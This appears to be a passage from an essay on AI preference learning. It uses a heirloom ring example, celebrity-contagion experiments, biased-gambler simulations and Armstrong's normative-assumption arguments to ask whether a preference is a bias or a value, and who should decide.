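One way to estimate how much of Ana's 60 units is an error is to examine her beliefs. If she keeps the ring only because she believes something false about it, most people would call that a mistake. The *false-belief criterion* counts such choices as errors. It is a third assumption that could separate the value reading from the bias reading, after assumptions about which outcomes differ and how people err. It is attractive because a designer who adopts it seems to judge only Ana's factual beliefs, not her tastes.

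### Three reasons to refuse the same offer

Ana might refuse the copy plus 40 units because she believes the original will sell for more, or because she believes it carries a physical trace of her grandmother that the copy lacks. She might also believe neither and still want the original. Both beliefs are false in her world, where a jeweler would pay the same for either ring and the machine has copied even the flakes of skin caught in the setting.

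All three versions of Ana swap only for more than 60 units, but new information affects them differently. The table gives the highest offer each would refuse, assuming she trusts the jeweler and the laboratory.

| What Ana believes about the original | At first | After a jeweler prices both rings | After a laboratory compares them |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will sell for 60 units more | 60 | 0 | 60 |
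| It holds something physical that the copy lacks | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A learner could tell these three apart, because a policy includes what Ana would do after talking to the jeweler. The false-belief criterion defines what she wants as whatever she would hold out for if she knew all the facts. That is 60 units for the Ana who believes neither, and nothing for the other two. Real motives are probably mixed. If her limit fell from 60 to 45 after the jeweler and then to 20 after the laboratory, the criterion would count 40 of the units as error and 20 as value.

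The resale belief is a mistake about money and has little to do with originals. If it were true, as it is for Kennedy's sweater, holding out for a better offer would make financial sense. But a learner can easily misinterpret the behavior this belief causes, as it could with the driver who didn't know about the tunnel. If the learner wrongly assumes that Ana knows the jeweler's price, it will infer that she treasures the ring, when she only wants the cash.

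The physical belief is harder to classify. If Ana thinks the two rings differ in what they are made of, she is wrong. But she may want the actual flakes of skin from her grandmother's hand, and the copy has only flakes of the same kind made by a machine. Her preference is then about the history of the skin rather than that of the ring, and no laboratory report would change it. She belongs in the bottom row of the table, though she might have trouble saying so.

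The criterion is also a normative assumption. After the jeweler speaks, the first Ana swaps for a single unit of cash. The natural explanation is that she wanted money all along and now knows how to get it. Her behavior also fits a reward function that gives the original an extra 60 units before the jeweler speaks and none afterward, since a state can include everything she has heard. On that account, she was right to refuse the earlier offers, and the jeweler changed what Ana wants. The behavior of Armstrong's agent with two buttons was ambiguous in the same way.

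To rule this out, an experiment's designer has to assume that information corrects people's beliefs without changing what they want. That assumption is usually sensible, but not always. Someone who learns that a favorite song began as a soap commercial may stop enjoying it, even though they were never wrong about how it sounds.

### What makes a sweater worth more

Psychologists have studied the causes of such preferences mostly through celebrities' belongings. In *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011) compared three reasons people might value these objects: they remind their owners of someone, they are easy to resell, or buyers believe in *contagion*, the idea that something of a person passes into an object through touch. Believers usually think that what passes is immaterial, so no laboratory test could refute their belief, unlike the physical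 belief in the example of Ana's table.

In the first experiment, 217 people (after exclusions) named someone they considered very moral, very immoral or a mixture of the two. Some had to name a celebrity and others someone they knew. They then imagined owning that person's sweater, watch or gloves, and rated how much they wanted it. In *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, Chan, Jin and colleagues calculated from the published statistics that the owner's morality explained about 22% of the variation in these ratings, and fame about 5%. Morality also affected how much people wanted to touch the person or the object, while fame mainly affected whether they thought others would pay for the object.

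This is weak evidence for contagion. One of the two questions about touch asked how much people would like to hold the object, which is close to asking whether they want it. Chan, Jin and colleagues also note that the analysis linking these motives to the objects' value was only correlational and found weak effects or none.

The second experiment was better because it changed the facts about a single object. Its 455 participants named either a living celebrity they admired or a living person they considered evil, and imagined bidding on eBay for a sweater that this person had owned. They rated how willing they were to buy it compared with an identical used sweater that had belonged to someone else. Then they learned one new fact about the sweater and rated it again. Some learned that the celebrity had either worn it often or never opened the box. Others learned that it would be either easy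 or hard to resell.

People were keener to buy an admired celebrity's sweater if the celebrity had worn it often, and chance would produce an effect that large less than once in a thousand tries. Frequent wear made people less keen to buy a hated owner's sweater, but chance would produce an effect that large about one time in ten. Easy resale made both kinds of sweater more attractive. Participants also rated how pleasant the sweater would be to wear. Frequent wear clearly made an admired person's sweater more pleasant and a hated person's less so, which a wish to make money doesn't easily explain.

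In *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, Newman and Bloom (2014) later tested whether cleaning removes the value by asking 435 people what they would bid for a celebrity's sweater. Smithsonian magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity* gives the results. People bid 14.5% less for an admired celebrity's sweater if professionals had sterilized it, and 8.9% less if they could never resell it. Moving it to the auction house, where other people would handle it, made almost no difference. For a despised owner's sweater, sterilizing it raised bids by 17.2% and moving it by 9.4%.

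Real auctions showed a similar pattern. Three people who didn't know the hypothesis judged how much its owner had probably touched each of 2,074 lots that had belonged to Kennedy, Marilyn Monroe or the fraudster Bernie Madoff. The more Kennedy or Monroe had probably touched an item, the further its price exceeded the auction house's estimate. Madoff's belongings showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. Contact made no difference for items that sold for more than $10,000, most of which were jewelry.

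When Chan, Jin and colleagues planned a direct replication of the 2011 experiments with 1,200 people, they knew of no published one. Chambers (2025), in *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, accepted the plan in principle before anyone had collected data. Participants will also say how much they would like to meet the celebrity by video call. If their answers follow the same pattern as the wish for a handshake, physical touch may matter less than the contagion theory implies.

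### Causes that need no false belief

These experiments show that the preference depends partly on touch and partly on resale. But they change the object's history as well as people's beliefs about essences, since whether a celebrity wore a sweater for years or left it in its box is part of the sweater's history. Ana would probably care less about a ring that her grandmother had kept in a drawer, and she could feel that way without believing in an essence.

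Sterilizing the sweater removes real traces, such as the smell, and alters an object that some buyers would want left as it was, so it may not be a cleaner test even though it doesn't change who wore the sweater. Collectors pay less for an antique table that has been sanded, and nobody attributes that to magical thinking. The sweater's bidders may have had similar reasons.

Even if a belief in essences caused the whole 14.5% drop and resale separately accounted for another 8.9%, most of the bid (76.6%) would remain. Some of that is what any used sweater is worth. The rest could come from fond associations or from caring about the sweater's history, and these figures can't separate the two.

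There is also evidence that believing in contagion isn't enough to produce the preference. Gjersoe and colleagues cite research in which four- and five-year-old Hindu children in India were more sensitive to contagion than American children. In another study, Indian adults worried about a donor's character for a wider range of transplants than Americans did, including skin grafts and pacemakers. If a belief in contagion were the whole cause, Indians should care more than Americans whether a celebrity's sweater is the original, but they care less. If individualism explains the difference, as Gjersoe and colleagues think, the American preference may rest on both a doubtful belief and a genuine value. A learner that discarded the preference because of the belief would then discard the value as well.

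With art, a false belief may play an even smaller part. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments in which people read about an original object and its duplicate. The experiments varied the type of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the duplicate were made. Newman and Bloom concluded that people value an original artwork partly because the artist touched it and partly because it came from a unique creative act.

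Someone who prizes the performance can have every fact right, because the artist did create the original and the copyist only copied it. The false-belief criterion would therefore not class this part of the preference as an error. Someone who prizes the artist's touch may or may not believe in an essence. Two people could pay the same premium for the same painting, and the criterion would class one premium as value and the other as error.

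Kreuzbauer and colleagues doubt that performance and touch are the main causes, since both also go into making a watch, which people value mostly for how well it works. They think the artist's expression has to take shape in one particular object. They expect three marble sculptures to be worth less each if a machine carves them from a sculptor's single clay model than if she carves all three by hand. A buyer who cares about this can be right about how each sculpture came to exist. The buyer would be wrong only if they thought some of the sculptor's mind was literally in the marble.

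Psychologists can therefore disagree about what causes a preference, and the answer can affect whether it meets the criterion. Better experiments could settle many of these disagreements, but they couldn't justify the criterion.

### From a cause to a mistake

Smithsonian magazine calls contagion a "nonsensical belief", and Newman and Bloom call it magical thinking. Even if they are right about the belief, three more things must be true before we can conclude that a buyer is wrong to want the sweater. The buyer must hold the belief, not just behave like someone who does. The preference must depend on the belief now. And the buyer must be better off without a preference that depends on a false belief.

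The second step fails more often than we might expect. A man might take up running because he thinks it will cure his baldness, and still love it after he learns that it won't. Ana may have believed as a child that her grandmother lived on in the ring. If she has given up that belief and still wants the ring, the belief explains where her preference came from but no longer supports it. To find out whether a preference still depends on a belief, a researcher would have to change the belief and see what happens to the preference. Telling people that a celebrity never wore a sweater doesn't test this, because someone who believes in essences and someone who only cares about history would both lose interest.

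An experiment couldn't establish the last step. Every preference has causes, including those we call values, and explaining why Ana likes music wouldn't show that she is mistaken to like it. *The Vanity of Small Differences*, a paper about judgments of art, argues that contagion effects are "not unambiguously irrational" even if they are rooted in magical thinking. One can dispute that claim, but more precise measurements of the effects wouldn't settle it.

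The third step seems right for the Ana who only wants to sell. She wants money, and the false belief gets her less of it, so she is failing by her own standards. The step is less obviously right for an Ana who wants to be near her grandmother and believes that her grandmother is somehow present in the ring. If nothing can satisfy that want, a designer could conclude that the ring is worth nothing to her. The designer could also conclude that the ring is the nearest thing to what she wants, and that she would choose it over the copy even if she knew the truth. The criterion alone isn't enough to decide between these conclusions, because the answer depends on what she would want after giving up the belief.

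### Making a gambler lose

Experiments can show more when everyone agrees on what the person wants. The slot-machine players studied by Biechy and colleagues want only payouts. A player repeatedly picks one of several machines, each paying 1 or nothing with a fixed probability. The player has a range of guesses about each machine's payout rate, draws one guess per machine at random, and plays the machine with the highest drawn guess. An observer sees which machines the player picks, but not what they pay.

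A player with a fixed bias sees a win as a win with probability *u*, and sees a loss as a win with probability *v*. A machine that really pays with probability *μ* then seems to pay with probability

*uμ* + *v*(1 − *μ*)

If *u* is 0.75 and *v* is 0.15, machines that pay 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time seem to the biased player to pay 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An unbiased player who starts with the same beliefs, and whose machines really pay at those second rates, sees wins and losses with the same probabilities and so picks each machine as often as the biased player does. This is the argument behind Theorem 4.3, the result about passive observers described earlier. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, programs trained to spot the biased players were right half the time.

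One simulated player had a *u* of 0.3 and a *v* of 0.8, which makes the best machine look like the worst. This player prefers the machine that pays least, and is indistinguishable from an unbiased player in a world where that machine pays most. The sign-reversed reading of Ana was similar, except that it reversed what she wants rather than what the world is like.

An observer who can intervene may do better than one who only watches. Biechy and colleagues also consider a player with confirmation bias, who is more likely to see a loss as a win the more she trusts the machine. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 such players settled on a machine that paid only half the time and became almost certain that it always paid.

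To expose this bias, the observer secretly stops the player's machine from paying. Suppose the player expects to win five times out of six, with about as much confidence as if she had seen five wins and one loss. After 16 forced losses, an unbiased player has the equivalent of five wins and 17 losses, and expects to win 23% of the time. A biased player who saw every loss as a win has the equivalent of 21 wins and one loss, and expects to win 95% of the time. The unbiased player will probably leave for another machine, and the biased player will stay.

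Theorem 5.2 states that if the player initially trusts the machine enough, this single choice reveals the bias with as small a chance of error as the observer likes, given enough forced losses. In the simulations, it took 16 rounds to separate the two types almost completely when the observer also dictated which machine to play, and 27 when players could leave. The theory guaranteed that 260 rounds would be enough.

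The same test can fail for a fixed bias. Suppose a player misses one win in four but never mistakes a loss for a win. To her, a machine that pays 80% of the time looks the same as a machine that pays 60% of the time looks to an unbiased player. If the observer stops both machines from paying, both players see only losses and lose faith at the same rate, so the observer can't tell them apart. A player who sometimes mistakes losses for wins would react differently from an unbiased one, but the paper doesn't work out how well an observer could use this. It also leaves open whether watching alone could reveal a confirmation bias.

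### Why the test doesn't work on the ring

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which assumes that the learner already knows the full policy. The observer of the slot machines doesn't, because it has never seen how the player reacts to a long run of losses. The intervention reveals that reaction.

Filling the gap is enough to expose the bias because Biechy and colleagues have fixed nearly everything else. The players all want payouts, they all choose by the same rule, and each is either unbiased or biased in a way the observer knows in advance. The observer already has the reward function and only needs to infer the planner. If players could want other things, one who stayed after 16 losses might just like the machine. Biechy and colleagues accept that real choices may reflect habits or changing goals, and they say their guarantees hold only for the kinds of user they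 assume.

A version of their test would work on the Ana who believes the original will sell for more. She and the observer agree that money is the payoff, so her assistant could take both rings to ten jewelers. Suppose each jeweler offers the same price for both. If Ana changes her mind, she had an ordinary false belief. If she remembers only the jeweler who hesitated over the original, and becomes more confident, she is behaving like the gambler with confirmation bias. The assistant wouldn't have to fake any offers, which matters because Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating outcomes outside the model "should be strictly prohibited". They also think that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users.

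There is no such test for the Ana who believes neither thing and still wants the ring. The original doesn't provide anything that an experimenter could withhold. Secretly replacing it with the copy would reveal nothing, since she can't tell the two apart. If the experimenter then tells her about the swap, she asks for her grandmother's ring back, whether her preference is a bias or a value.

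## What people say and how their minds are built

If no test of Ana's choices can show whether her preference for originals is a bias or a value, asking her will not settle it either. Suppose she says, "I know it is silly, but I want the real one." This gives the learner no new information, because her answers are part of the policy it already has, and it would still need a way to tell whether what she says is true.

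### Whether to believe her

What Ana says depends on what she wants, how well she knows herself, and how sensible she wants to seem. The learner can infer 60 units in the reward function from "I want the real one" only if it makes the normative assumption that the part of her planner that produces her words is honest and accurate.

Armstrong's simplest example is about regret, meaning the ordinary feeling. A man gets either a sword or a phone at random, and says he is happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone. A learner that assumes people express regret truthfully can conclude that he values the sword more, but not yet that he is rational. He might always act against his own wants, so that he wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but ends up telling the truth. If he also keeps trying to get swords, though, the simplest remaining explanation is that he is rational and likes them.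 A preference for simple explanations can therefore help the learner once it has an assumption about speech.

This assumption is false as it stands, because people also praise presents they dislike, especially when a beloved but formal relative is watching. Each exception makes the assumption longer, so the inference relies less on simplicity. One reader of Armstrong's post also imagined a person who regrets every choice, in which case the learner could infer nothing from the regret.

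Ana's regret could support either reading. If she kept the ring and later wished she had taken the 40 units, that would suggest a bias. If she accepted 70 units and missed the ring for years, that would suggest she wanted it even more than her choices implied, unless the error that made her overvalue the ring also made her miss it.

Ana's actual sentence is harder to interpret. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists remarks that reveal how people judge themselves and others. Some are about rewards, such as "I want chocolate now", and some are about rationality, such as "I'm irrational around them". Her sentence contains one of each. A learner that trusts what people say about their wants will set *d*, the extra reward she gets from the original, to 60, while one that trusts what they say about their mistakes will set *b*, her label error, to 60. No learner can do both, because *d*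 and *b* add up to 60.

But Ana could mean several things by "silly." She may be laughing at herself before someone like Kevin Kelly does. She may mean that she can't give a reason for her preference, which is also true of most people's taste in music. Or she may think she would be better off without it, and only this last meaning supports the bias reading. A friend could ask whether she would stop caring about the difference if she could, but the learner already has her answer to that question too.

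*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation* (2024) considers a related conflict between the policies citizens choose, such as ways to subsidize solar panels, and the reasons they give for choosing them. It proposes that people and software estimate the citizens' values together. Ana's choices do match her statement "I want the real one", so her conflict is between two things she says.

What Ana says may also depend on how the conversation begins. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed how people assessed their own values, and conclude that a learner can't simply adopt a person's view of her own rationality. Ana might leave out "I know it is silly" if an interviewer first asks about her grandmother, but say little else if the first question is whether she would pay extra for one of two identical phones.

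### Labeling the unreliable answers

A designer could teach the learner which statements to trust, using a database of statements that people have labeled as true, misleading or false. *Normative assumptions* objects that the labels are also statements by people, so they can be wrong in the same way. Someone who says "I am not racist" may be wrong, and may be just as wrong when he labels that statement true. If other people label it instead, their own biases affect what counts as a bias in him.

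In Ana's case, someone would have to label "I know it is silly" as true or false. Kelly would probably label it true, and his critic in The New Atlantis would probably label it false. A learner trained on either person's labels might then apply the same judgment to every heirloom.

Armstrong suggests starting with emotions. People would choose the main emotions and life stories that matter to them and train a system to recognize these. The system would then use them to interpret what people say and to generate its own questions. It might recognize grief and family loyalty in Ana's sentence and discount "silly", or recognize embarrassment about a habit and take "silly" at face value. Armstrong accepts that this method still relies on people answering questions. He expects it to fail less badly than letting a system find its own categories, but he hasn't tested this hunch.

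Ana's other values might also help. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so an AI can infer values from other values as well as from behavior. If Ana cares about her family's past, caring about the ring seems to follow. But Kelly could reply that the copy would remind Ana of her grandmother just as well. The learner would need to know which steps from one value to another are reasonable, and the two sides disagree about such steps.

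### Working against oneself

How people respond to their own tendencies may be better evidence than what they call them. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* describes an agent whose prices depend partly on a random number it has just heard. If the number gets a quarter of the weight, the agent would offer $35 for a $20 box of chocolates after hearing 80, and $16 after hearing 4. Whenever it knows about this effect in advance, it stops its future self from hearing the number. Armstrong thinks this justifies calling the effect a bias, because the agent has a model of its own values and the number isn't part of it. He proposes defining an agent's reward function as the one it models itself as having.

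Ana could also take precautions, but the theorem covers these like any other actions, so they can't show whether her preference is a bias or a value. She could ask a friend to mix up the two rings before she negotiates, so that she no longer knows which one to hold out for. That would suggest that she sees her preference as a bias. Or she could engrave a tiny mark inside the original so that nobody can switch them. That would suggest that she sees her preference as a value, but she might well do the same if she irrationally overvalued originals.

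People also change their minds about what they really want. A reader of Armstrong's post imagined a philosopher who takes heroin and keeps reconsidering whether it gives him what he really wants. Introspection, an argument or a brain scan could change his mind again, and he might never know when he had finished reconsidering. Armstrong agreed that in principle there may be no fact about which drives are values, but thought we can make good judgments in practice.

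### Three levels of access

So far the learner knows everything Ana would do but nothing about how her brain produces that behavior. Armstrong calls this *black-box* access in *Learning human preferences*. With *white-box* access, the learner would also see her algorithm, as a set of modules and the connections between them. With *structured white-box* access, it would also know what each module does, as if someone had labeled the modules "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

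With white-box access, meaning the ability to read the code, we could tell apart the two short programs we considered earlier for Ana. We would see whether the 60 units came from the module that scores the options or the one that picks between them.

They would still have to decide that the scoring module is her reward function. If they also included the step that adds the 60 units in the reward function, her preference would count as a value instead of a bias, even though the program would be the same.

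Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works well when we infer an algorithm from behavior, but not when we label the algorithm's parts. Suppose we require only that beliefs and preferences respond to observations and feed into an action selector. We could then swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences". We could also shrink both modules to wires and call the rest of the brain the action selector. This resembles the account on which Ana wants nothing.

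To exclude such labels, we have to say more about what the words mean. Armstrong suggests, for example, that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs. That would rule out some absurd labels, but it wouldn't settle Ana's case, because a superstition can last as long as a love of family.

### Why Alice called

In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, looking inside an algorithm does reveal what someone wants. Alice is playing Bob at Texas hold'em, where players combine their own two cards with five shared ones. She has two kings, and the shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of 990 possible hands. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold and let him win, or call, in which case the better hand takes the money.

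Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. The table shows a program for each motive. The 30% figure for what Alice might infer from Bob's behavior is invented.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
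|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | The cards | Bob's behavior |
| Estimate for this hand | 99.9% | 30% |
| Rule | Call if above 50% | Call if below 50% |
| Decision | Call | Call |

Someone who can read Alice's program and trusts its variable names can tell what she wants. Watching her play more hands would also help. If Bob looked nervous, the Alice who wants him might put her chances of winning at 80% and fold, while the Alice who wants money would still call. Watching Ana respond to more offers would not help, because her two programs agree on every offer.

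Even in Alice's case, watching her play more hands helps only because we already assume a lot about people. *Figuring out what Alice wants* points out that there could be an Alice who wants Bob but acts as if she wants money in every situation, even when confiding in her closest friends. We rule her out because she doesn't fit our models of human beings.

### The modeler and the assessor

Armstrong used a similar approach to explain why anchoring is a bias and taste isn't. His simplified person watches a film clip and then names a price for a bar of chocolate. In some clips, a character wonders what to pay for the bar and spins a wheel that lands on £0.01 or £100. In others, a character bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. The person offers £1 after the £0.01 spin or if the bar has no nuts, and £3 after the £100 spin or if it has nuts. Someone who saw only these prices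 would have no reason to treat the wheel and the nuts differently.

The person's mind has a *modeler* and an *assessor*, which both receive the clip and the question. The modeler lists the important variables and passes them to the assessor, which returns a price for the modeler to announce. After the wheel spin, the modeler passes on only the question of what a chocolate bar is worth. The wheel still affects the price because the assessor also received the clip. After the bite, the modeler passes on the question and whether the bar has nuts.

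Armstrong then adds a normative assumption, that a variable the modeler doesn't pass on is irrelevant to the person's reward function. Under this assumption, anchoring is a bias and the liking for nuts is probably a preference. But he also describes a second agent with the same prices, whose modeler passes on the wheel's result but not the nuts.

| Agent | Modeler passes on | Effect of the wheel | Effect of the nuts |
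|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Nuts | Bias | Preference |
| Reversed | Wheel's result | Preference | Bias |

Armstrong accepts both classifications of the reversed agent, though he wouldn't call it human.

Provenance can take the place of the nuts in this example. Ana learns which of two rings her grandmother wore, and values the original at 100 units and the copy at 40. Her assessor could add the extra 60 units for either of two reasons. If her modeler passes on only the ring's shape and metal, and the assessor adds the units because the label reaches it directly, her preference is a bias. Her preference can be a value if the modeler passes on the fact that her grandmother wore this ring and the assessor adds the units because of that fact.

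Ana's preference isn't yet certain to be a value, because Armstrong's assumption only rules variables out. Someone who had read about anchoring might keep the wheel's number in mind only to correct for it. To classify Ana's preference as a value, a designer also has to assume that when a person deliberately takes something into account and it raises her valuation, she cares about it.

By this standard, Ana's remark "I know it is silly, but I want the real one" suggests a value, since she could hardly say it if provenance weren't part of how she pictured the choice. Judged by her self-model, the word "silly" suggests a bias. Armstrong's own proposals can therefore give conflicting answers about her preference.

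The modeler test also seems too strict about wants that people have never had to consider. Before the copying machine existed, every ring Ana had owned was an original, so there was no reason for her modeler to pass along a ring's provenance. The test would have classified her attachment to the original as a bias until someone offered her a copy and she thought about it.

### Where the labels come from

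A scan of Ana's brain wouldn't have a part labeled "modeler". Even in Alice's short program, the labels could be wrong. One number rises when Bob looks confident, and we took it to measure the strength of his hand. But if Alice thinks he is a bluffer, a high number might mean that she expects a weak hand. Armstrong would check how the number changes with experience. If it adjusts upward after a confident Bob turns out to have good cards, it probably estimates the strength of his hand.

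A similar check could show that some signal in Ana's brain tracks who owned an object, but not whether that signal reflects something she wants or a mistake she is making.

A reader of *Figuring out what Alice wants* added that we need assumptions even to say which models and judgments in a brain are the person's own. When Ana imagines what her grandmother would have wanted, her brain contains a model of someone who wants the ring to stay in the family. A scanner might find that desire, and the learner would have to work out whether Ana shares it. The same reader expected most neuroscientists to say such scans wouldn't be possible within ten years. Armstrong conceded that he might have been "a bit glib" about neuroscience.

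Systems that model many people's preferences have a similar problem with labels. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a component can predict people's choices well without corresponding to any stable value. It recommends checking that the component persists when the data change and still works on new questions, and asking people whether its label is right. To answer that last question, Ana would have to say what a part of her mind is for, and she may know even less about that than about why she wants the ring.

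There may also be no such part. One reader suggested that preferences could be something onlookers calculate from many features of a brain, even though nothing in the brain performs the calculation. Armstrong largely agreed. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that a statement about what someone prefers is an interpretation, not a fact about the world. It feels like a fact because people instinctively interpret one another in similar ways. An AI without those instincts could predict everyone perfectly and conclude that humans are fully rational, and Armstrong says it would not be wrong.

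The reader whose comment had prompted that post replied by comparing preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and neither scale is much simpler than the other. Either way, some things really are hotter than others. He thought it was equally a fact that he preferred a happy life to one of agony, whatever numbers anyone assigned to it.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks Ana might secretly want the opposite of everything she pursues. It is less useful for the ring, because she would feel no agony if she wore the copy without knowing it, and what she feels may be separate from what she wants.

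### Liking, wanting and approving

A proposal on the AI Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, divides preferences into three types. *Liking* is the pleasure a person experiences. *Wanting* is what moves her to act. *Approving* is her considered view of what she should do, especially if it fits how she sees herself. The three don't always occur together. For example, an addict may want a drug he no longer likes and doesn't approve of, and many people like and approve of a hobby they rarely feel moved to start.

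The proposal would measure liking from facial expressions and body language, wanting from actions (using inverse reinforcement learning), and approving from people's ratings. It would then put all three on the same scale and combine them. Each measurement needs an assumption. Inverse reinforcement learning in its usual form would count Ana's full 60 units as wanting, and the ratings are another kind of testimony.

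To measure liking, the designer must also decide whether Ana should know which ring she is wearing. She will enjoy both equally if she doesn't know, but if she does, she may enjoy the original more, like the viewers who preferred paintings labeled as human work.

Suppose the designer decides that she shouldn't know, and an assistant scores her two options from 0 to 100. She is offered the copy plus 40 units and really thinks it would be silly to refuse.

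| Option | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ring | 60 | 95 | 40 | 65 |
| Take the copy and 40 units | 60 | 50 | 80 | 63 |

An assistant keeps the ring if it decides by the wanting score or the average, and swaps it if it decides by the approving score. One formula in the proposal subtracts each score from 100, squares the results and adds them up, and a lower total is better. Squaring counts heavily against an option that does badly on any one measure. Keeping the ring gets 5,225 and swapping gets 4,500, so an assistant using this formula swaps.

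The proposal leaves the choice of formula to each situation, and suggests asking people how they want their preferences combined. Armstrong's later plan has a more definite order. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, it sorts preferences into levels and combines them from the top down. "I know it is silly" is an attitude toward "I want the real one", so it would come first. But Armstrong is reluctant to discard a preference entirely, even if a higher one would normally overrule it, and would rather give it a very low weight. If that reduced Ana's 60 units to 10, her assistant would trade the ring for the copy plus 11 units.

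When the three types conflict, the proposal suggests that an AI ask the person for confirmation or help her think the question through. If the object is an original, the assistant should also keep it in the meantime, since a mistaken swap is harder to undo than a missed offer. It could tell her that she seems equally happy with either ring when she doesn't know which it is, that she keeps refusing money to accept the copy instead, and that she calls this silly. She might then take the money, or she might stop apologizing for the ring. The assistant would still have to assume that her new answer was more reliable than her old one.

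## Who should choose the assumptions

Somebody has to decide which of Ana's answers her assistant should trust. A designer who instead relies on a list of features or a theory of error faces a similar decision. The company that builds the assistant, Ana, experts on human judgment, the public or the assistant itself could make it.

### How far people agree about mistakes

It would hardly matter who chose the assumptions if everyone agreed about what counts as a mistake, and to a large extent people do agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we constantly judge what other people want and where they go wrong, and that our judgments often match. Their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so people must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn by watching behavior.

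The same paper collects evidence that this agreement has limits. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. She attributed this to contrasting ideas of what a person is, not to differences in knowledge or experience. Americans and Indians also value some originals differently, such as Kennedy's sweater, so a learner's conclusion could depend on where its designers grew up.

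People within one culture disagree too. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of decision theory. Their participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some reversed their judgment when the researchers argued for one side. Besides the effect of question order mentioned earlier, the paper cites evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases.

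Armstrong and Mindermann infer that any division of a policy into wants and errors also contains information about the person who made the division, including their culture, personality and past. Some judgments can still be better than others. The participants who changed their minds may have understood the gambles better the second time. But an equally skillful argument for the other side might have persuaded people too, and a learner that relies on the later answer would then favor whichever side argued last.

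### The company that builds the learner

In practice the developer usually chooses, sometimes without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, expect programmers to try out assumptions, watch what the system does and adjust them, because writing a full list by hand would be far too complex. Programmers also add assumptions when they correct an "obvious" error or give data an "obvious" label. For example, an engineer who cleans Ana's log by deleting the times she turned down free money moves the learner toward the bias reading, without having thought about heirlooms.

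Still, the learner can't start without assumptions, and a company is at least an identifiable party that customers and courts can hold responsible. It can also publish the assumptions it chooses. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that one purpose of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how the company's models should behave, is to let the public read, inspect and debate the rules.

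When a company chooses the assumptions, its choice applies to everyone it serves. Suppose a company treats the preference for originals as a bias and swaps the heirlooms of a million customers for copies plus 10 units each. If one customer in ten values the original at 60 units more than the copy, 900,000 people gain 10 units and 100,000 lose 50. The total rises by 4 million units, so a company that looked only at the total would consider the swaps a success. A commission on each swap would give it another reason not to look closely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if a developer builds a single system to serve the combined preferences of humanity. Less is at stake with heirlooms, but the customers who lose them have no more say in the decision.

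The rules the leading companies publish lean toward letting Ana decide. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the programmer's way. Claude should care about a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. A ring that Ana owns and wears is clearly within her purview.

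OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the five values that organize the new version is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. A model that follows this subsection is learning people's preferences, so it needs normative assumptions, as any preference learner does.

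Neither set of rules gives a probability that Ana's attachment is a mistake. An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, asked models to empower users to make "their own best decisions". This is difficult to apply to Ana because keeping the ring is her own decision, but if her attachment is a bias, it isn't her best one. OpenAI (2025) recognized that empowering users can conflict with preventing harm, though its examples were self-harm and violence, which are much easier to call harmful than a refused trade. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the latest version philosophically similar to the old one. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

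A developer that follows these rules would probably build an agent that lets Ana keep her ring, or asks her about it. If a developer builds a trading agent without ever thinking about heirlooms, what the agent does with the ring will depend on which features its engineers listed.

### Ana herself

The ring belongs to Ana, and she bears the loss if the choice is wrong. Overruling her for her own good would be *paternalism*, which many people find objectionable even when it works. A patient may refuse an operation even if her surgeon is right about her chances, because it is her body. Similarly, Ana can have the authority to decide about her ring even if she is not an especially good judge of her own mind.

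But she may hand over her affairs to an assistant because she makes bad trades. In that case she wants its judgment in place of her own, and the assistant needs some standard for telling her bad trades from her good ones. Her own account of them may not be reliable enough, because she has blind spots and her answers can change with the order of the questions.

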